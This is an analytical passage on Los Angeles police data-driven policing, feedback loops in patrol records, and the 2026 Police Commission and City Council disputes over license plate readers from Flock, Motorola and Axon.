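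Under LASER, a false gang entry could raise a person's score. DICFP has no such score, but a false card can still influence a mission. Hackman and colleagues promise a check for warrant, parole and probation entries but describe no similar check for a disputed card.

Accurate cards can also give a distorted picture. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, citing a 2024 state report on racial profiling, writes that LAPD officers fill out cards more often when they perceive a detained person as Black, multiracial or Latino. If so, these groups make up an even larger share of the cards than of the people police stop.

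### Does past policing feed future policing?

The coalition argues that patrols based on police records keep returning to the same streets because those records reflect past policing. A lawyer who organizes with the coalition writes in an essay for the Social Science Research Council that data give this kind of policing "a veneer of scientific objectivity."

A small example shows how the loop could work. Suppose streets A and B each have 100 drug offenses a month, and police start with six patrols on A and four on B. If each patrol records five offenses, the records will show 30 on A and 20 on B, although both streets have the same number.

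If police divide the patrols in proportion to recorded crime, A keeps six patrols indefinitely. If they instead move two patrols each month to the street with more recorded crime, B has none by the third month and appears to have no drug offenses.

Now suppose victims on each street also report 20 burglaries a month, regardless of how many patrols there are. The first month's totals are 50 for A and 40 for B, and dividing patrols in proportion to these totals moves the split toward five each.

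| Records and rule | Month 1 (A, B) | Month 2 (A, B) | Month 3 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' records, proportional division | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Officers' records, two patrols move to the "busier" street | 6, 4 | 8, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Officers' records and victims' reports, proportional division | 6, 4 | 5.6, 4.4 | 5.3, 4.7 |

Victims' reports weaken the loop only if people on both streets are equally willing to call the police. If the streets have the same number of burglaries but victims report 24 on A and 16 on B, the patrols stay at six and four. The example also assumes that patrols do not deter crime. If they did, the extra patrols on A would leave fewer offenses to record there and slow the loop.

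The weekly goals in DICFP mostly concern crimes such as burglary, robbery and vehicle theft, which police usually learn about from victims. So the coalition's argument is weaker for the map of 26 stolen cars than for drug arrests or field interview cards.

Officers decide whom to stop and what to write on the cards, so LAPD's answer that its data start with the public does not hold for the cards. Hackman and colleagues also tell the officers who plan missions to review the cards from each mission and to judge its success partly by the "intelligence gathered." A mission that produces many cards can therefore look successful and supply material for the next one, even if it prevented no crime.

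Brayne saw that searches alone could add to suspicion of a person. A detective looking up a juvenile in a national database could see how many other users had searched for the same name. He took this as a useful sign, telling Brayne, "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught."

These examples show that a loop is possible under DICFP, but not how strong it is. To measure its strength, a researcher would need to compare LAPD's mission sheets with the cards and arrests that came before and after them, and with victims' reports from the same streets.

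### The claims about 2016

LAPD set up its first bureau operations center in South Bureau in March 2016, after a winter rise in homicides and shootings. Until October it ran 20 hours every day. It coordinated police work in four Areas that together had about 48 percent of the city's violent gun crime. LAPD says the center "significantly reduced violent crime" over three years, and it later opened one in each of the other bureaus.

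The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition says this account leaves out the center's "deadly effect" on South Los Angeles. According to its 2020 letter, LAPD killed 19 people in 2016, 13 of them between March and October. The coalition connects eight of those deaths to the operations center "and/or 'gang suppression' efforts." In the letter, it does not identify the eight or say how many involved the center itself.

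The timing is weak evidence for the coalition's claim. March through October is two-thirds of a year, so about 13 of the 19 killings would have happened in those months if they had been spread evenly. Police might still have killed more people in the four Areas than they otherwise would have, but the citywide count isn't enough to establish that. The coalition would need to find out where each person died, whether the officers were on a mission from the center, and what led them to that person, and then compare the four Areas with similar places that had no center.

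LAPD's claim has a similar gap, because a fall in crime after March 2016 could have had other causes. The department opened the center after a sharp rise in violence, when some decline was likely anyway, and it was using several other strategies at the same time. Both claims could be true, since extra patrols might prevent some shootings by residents but lead to more by police. Because the other bureaus got their centers later, LAPD could test both claims by comparing the change in violent crime and police killings after each bureau's center opened with the change over the same period in bureaus that did not yet have one.

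## Disputes before the Police Commission

On July 14, 2020, three months after LAPD announced DICFP, Hamid Khan wrote to the Police Commission's data-policing committee on behalf of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. The coalition demanded that the commissioners stop the framework, cancel the Palantir contract, and end all policing based on locations or past offenders. It also told them to dismantle LAPD's wider surveillance system, including Suspicious Activity Reporting, license plate readers, drones, body cameras, and Stingrays, which imitate cell towers to locate phones. The coalition gave the commissioners two weeks to answer.

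The copy of the letter on the coalition's website includes no reply. The commissioners may have replied separately, but LAPD did not give up the systems on the coalition's list. According to the coalition, the department did not sign a contract to replace Palantir until July 2024.

LAPD's use of automated license plate readers (ALPRs) grew, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). In 2022, LAPD signed a five-year contract with Motorola for cameras on 140 patrol car roofs and 60 poles. In 2023, it switched on plate readers inside about 1,500 cars, and Chief Moore presented the commissioners with a plan to increase pole cameras by 50 percent in each of the next two years. The coalition wanted the Commission to abolish the technology, but the Commission had chosen to regulate it, approving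 a revised policy on plate data that February.

### Why the coalition rejects oversight

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition thinks rules help police keep their programs. Its main example is a 2014 report by the Vera Institute, a national nonprofit, and the Bureau of Justice Assistance. According to the coalition's *Data-Driven Policing*, the report called predictive policing a new "paradigm" and held up the LAPD's LASER program as an example, and LAPD officials later cited the report to defend LASER. *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* (Rahman 2022) quotes the report's description of LASER as a strategy that police "throughout the country can replicate to improve efficiency and effectiveness."

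The coalition is right that an endorsement like this helps shield a police department from criticism. But the coalition dates Vera's support to LASER's launch, and the report appeared two and a half years later. The report could have helped LAPD defend LASER and extend it to more Areas, but not start it. The Bureau of Justice Assistance had also paid for LASER, so its name on the report added little independent support.

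Citing emails it obtained, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition writes in its essay on surveillance reform that law professor Andrew Ferguson contacted an LAPD deputy chief a month after LASER ended. He suggested a "predictive policing 2.0" with more focus on police accountability. He also told a software company that a new accountability product need not work differently from its predictive one, "but it would be just pitched differently." PredPol's maker similarly rebranded, changing its name to Geolitica and adopting the slogan "Data-Driven Community Policing."

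These emails show that an outside adviser proposed a change in presentation, but they do not show that LAPD adopted it. LAPD was planning a similar approach before LASER ended, so DICFP cannot have begun with Ferguson's email. The essay includes no response from him.

The coalition also objects to what it calls "surveillance bureaucracy," laws that require police to get approval for new technology. New York City passed such a law in June 2020, requiring police to write policies for their surveillance tools and assess the tools' impact. The coalition writes that within months the law's supporters were calling it weak. Brian Hofer, who runs the reform group Secure Justice, proposed that LAPD adopt a similar approach and told officials that "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected" under his model. LAPD then included his proposals in a request for $213 million in extra funding.

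Hofer's remark is strong evidence that approval laws rarely end in a ban. The laws could still restrain police if departments drop or narrow weak proposals before a vote. Police may buy more technology with or without these laws, so to show that reform itself causes surveillance to grow, the coalition would need to compare cities that have them with similar cities that don't.

The end of LASER complicates the argument, because an audit the coalition had requested helped bring it about. In its 2020 letter, the coalition relies on another audit, the Inspector General's 2019 review of 348 suspicious activity reports, and says that 176 of the reports failed to meet basic standards. The coalition uses oversight to expose programs but does not accept it as a remedy. It similarly describes its weekly attendance at Commission meetings as a chance to watch police leaders and protest against them.

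Rahman, who organizes with the coalition, argues that a reform that only stops police from using data would return them to the personal judgment that data was supposed to improve. Rahman concludes that only abolishing the police would solve this problem. Someone who wants to keep the police could accept the premise and conclude instead that police need better data and tighter rules.

### The case for enforceable limits

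The Inspector General, some council members and groups such as Secure Justice want those tighter rules. California already bars police from sharing plate data with federal agencies, and a 2024 city ordinance prohibits using city data for immigration enforcement. Supporters of contracts and audits argue that these bans have little effect if LAPD does not know who can see its data.

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General found that LAPD's 2023 agreement with Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that runs license plate readers, let the company use recordings for any purpose. LAPD staff also used Flock's application to search plate records from Axon, which makes the department's body cameras and in-car cameras, but LAPD had no written agreement on how Flock would protect those records. Fifteen other California agencies had access to LAPD's plate data, and LAPD did not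 regularly check their searches.

In July 2025, LAPD staff checked the department's own search records for the terms "ICE" and "immigration" and found neither. That is somewhat reassuring, but an officer could have entered another reason for a search, and the Inspector General's request did not cover other agencies in the Department of Homeland Security.

California's State Auditor told LAPD in 2020 to put better safeguards in its vendor contracts, and the Inspector General had to repeat the advice in the review six years later. The coalition can cite the delay as evidence that oversight does not restrain police. Reformers can answer that LAPD ignored advice it was not required to follow, which is why the Inspector General wants the Commission to approve every vendor agreement, including free ones.

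Some on the civil-liberties side want more than better contracts. In a May 29 motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2026), Councilmember Ysabel Jurado asked the Commission to make no new agreements with Flock and asked LAPD to plan the removal of Flock's cameras. Jurado cited a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that Flock was helping to build a nationwide surveillance network. The ACLU has a "Get the Flock Out" campaign, according to an image credit in the Daily Journal's *Time to break up with license plate readers*. But in July, Jurado called for "clear rules, enforceable privacy protections, meaningful oversight," which leaves room for plate readers from a company that accepts those terms.

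### The break with Flock

Percy's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* reports that LAPD let its Flock agreement lapse on July 11, 2026. The department said it wanted clearer terms on privacy, security and ownership of the data, and that it would keep negotiating. The Inspector General says the agreement ended in June. If so, LAPD used Flock's cameras for about a month without a current agreement.

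Flock, which sells plate readers, called the decision a surprise and said that police should use the devices only with strong privacy protections and clear oversight. The coalition has long argued that companies can easily accept this kind of reform.

The coalition planned a rally outside LAPD headquarters before the Commission met on July 14. In a statement quoted in MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission to Consider Suspending Automated License Plate Readers* (2026), the coalition rejected any "new and improved" contract and said that all plate readers, "regardless of company or vendor, are harmful and violent."

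The commissioners adopted the Inspector General's three recommendations:

- LAPD should suspend new plate readers and new contracts until the public has commented and the city has reassessed vendors and data practices, and any later agreement should need the Commission's approval;
- LAPD should audit its staff's use of plate data every year and warn them that misuse can lead to discipline;
- LAPD should keep standard records of stops that begin with a plate reader alert.

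The coalition had asked for an end to license plate readers, but the Police Commission approved only a suspension of new cameras. The suspension did not cover the existing Motorola and Axon cameras, including those in about 1,500 patrol cars. MyNewsLA's headline, *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026), is misleading because LAPD had already stopped using Flock and the suspension applied to new cameras from any company.

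At the meeting, LAPD Commander Randy Goddard called plate readers "a proven public safety tool," but the Inspector General's figures do not prove that. In August and September 2025, LAPD's cameras read plates about 210 million times, and the in-car cameras flagged 5,911 different plates. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles and made 74 arrests in 68 stops. They used high-risk tactics, which typically involve drawn guns and a call for backup, in 46 of those stops.

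Officers also confirmed 161 alerts as correct readings of the plate but then learned that the car was not stolen, about one such alert for every two recoveries. Some of these alerts may have involved cars that police had found but not yet taken off the list. The Inspector General warned that the records were incomplete, and the review did not estimate how many of the 337 recovered cars police would have found without plate readers.

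### The Axon pilot

The pause on new cameras did not last long. The Inspector General invited comments at an online session on July 30 and accepted written ones until August 6 (Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, *Public Listening Session*, 2026). Meanwhile, *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* (Barajas, 2026) reported on July 23 that LAPD was negotiating a new Flock contract. The coalition returned to the Commission on August 18 to challenge what its *Weekly Update 8/24* (2026) calls "continued lies" about plate readers.

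On September 22, ten weeks after voting for the pause, the Commission approved a pilot with Axon. A subcontractor would attach 30 plate readers to streetlights in Council District 3, in the west San Fernando Valley, for three months at no cost to the city. *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* (2026) mentions hundreds of devices, possibly because it counts a later expansion.

| Date in 2026 | Body and vote | Decision |
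|---|---|---|
| July 14 | Police Commission, approved | Pause new plate readers and contracts from all vendors |
| September 22 | Police Commission, approved | Allow the Axon pilot |
| October 6 | City Council, 10–4 | Take up the Commission's decision for review |
| October 20 | Council's Public Safety Committee, 3–2 | Recommend a veto |
| October 27 | City Council, 9–6 | Veto the pilot (failed, one vote short) |

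It is debatable whether LAPD had met the conditions for lifting the pause. Its chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, said the Commission had approved the pilot under "considerably more restrictive" rules, according to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). But the police chief did not notify the whole department of the new guidelines until October 16. Four days later, Councilmember Hugo Soto-Martinez was still asking who could see the data.

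*LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) reports that Soto-Martinez and Council President Marqueece Harris-Dawson had introduced the motion to review the decision. On October 27, Soto-Martinez asked for three changes before the pilot began: an independent audit of past use, Commission oversight of data sharing, and a limit on how many LAPD employees could use the system. Harris-Dawson voted against the veto, as did Bob Blumenfield, whose district would get the cameras.

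Supporters of the pilot argued that the cameras do not identify drivers or record immigration status, and that LAPD needs them because it is short of officers. These arguments address some fears about the cameras but do not settle the dispute over sharing the data, since anyone who knows whose car it is can track that person using the recorded plate, time and place.

A majority of the City Council voted against the license plate-reader pilot, but a veto needed ten votes, so the Commission's approval stood. MyNewsLA's headline, *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026), could suggest that most members supported the pilot. A tenth vote would have sent the agreement back to the Commission rather than banned plate readers, as Rainey (2026) explains in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*. Soto-Martinez wanted protections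 in place "before we install our cameras," a position the coalition rejects.

### Real-time crime centers

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition treats its opposition to license plate readers as part of its campaign against DICFP. In *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026), the coalition says that its campaign against data-driven policing is expanding to include real-time crime centers, offices where police use live information to direct officers. It calls them "spy hubs" that draw on plate data. The update does not mention DICFP, but the coalition argued in its 2020 letter that programs like DICFP "could not exist" without large amounts of surveillance equipment.

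That claim is too strong, because analysts could make DICFP's hot spot maps without cameras. Plate readers are more useful once a mission has begun and officers are looking for the cars listed in its packet.

The connection is also not evidence that plate readers predict crime. An alert means that a plate matches an existing record, such as a report of a stolen car. The Inspector General's 2026 review states that the system does not identify patterns and that LAPD does not use plate data for predictive policing, but it offers this as background and describes no test of it. The review also notes that users can select "crime analysis" as a reason for searching Motorola's database. Some analysts may therefore use plate data to study patterns, but the option does not show that they forecast anything. In Knock LA's *100 Automated License Plate Readers to be Installed in CD 11*, Councilmember Traci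 Park argues for the cameras by saying they help police "get ahead of crime," which does not describe how they work.

Funding explains the locations of the pole cameras better than prediction does, though LAPD puts some cameras in areas known for serious crime, which could be predictive in the broad sense. Of the 298 pole cameras that LAPD could use in July 2026, 238 came from council offices, donors or a loan from Flock, and nearly all of those were in the west San Fernando Valley and on the Westside. South Bureau's four Areas, which had nearly half of the city's violent gun crime in 2016, had only 16.

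The cameras in patrol cars fit the coalition's argument better. They scan plates whenever the car is on, so a DICFP mission that sends more cars to a street also collects more records of the people who park there. Police can later trace those people more easily. To show that the records also influence where police go next, the coalition would need evidence that analysts use them to choose missions.

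### What the Commission can stop

The Commission can reject an agreement, set policy and order a review. It has used these powers mostly to attach conditions to LAPD's technology. LAPD itself decided to end LASER, PredPol and its use of Flock, and the Commission's vote on plate readers came three days after the Flock agreement lapsed. But pressure at the Commission still matters. LAPD gave up LASER after a review the commissioners had ordered, and it dropped Flock while the Inspector General was preparing to report.

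Some agreements seem never to have gone to the Commission, since the Inspector General had to ask that free ones be sent to it. Flock lent LAPD 50 cameras after the Palisades fire of January 2025 under a six-month agreement that the city attorney never signed. The cameras were still there in July 2026. The Commission's July vote left older contracts in place, including Motorola's, which runs until June 2027. Flock also sells its cameras to businesses and homeowners' groups, which the Commission does not oversee.

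Council members have another kind of control because many cameras depend on their money or consent. Two council districts paid for 139 of the pole cameras. In January 2026, the Los Angeles City Council (2026) adopted a committee report on a Los Angeles Police Foundation donation of plate readers for the Wilshire Area. The foundation is a private charity that supports LAPD.

Kang (2026) reported in *LAPD's plan to install license plate readers on Western Avenue hits roadblock* on November 12 that Council District 13, which Soto-Martinez represents, had declined a donation of plate readers from Axon and was considering cameras without the technology instead. By then, two weeks after his veto failed, his office had kept Axon's plate readers off its part of Western Avenue without needing ten votes.

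The Commission will face the larger question again because of the Axon pilot. A three-month trial that began after the October 27 vote cannot end before late January 2027. Councilmember John Lee, who supported the pilot, has asked the commissioners to audit the results and confirm that safeguards are in place before they allow more cameras.
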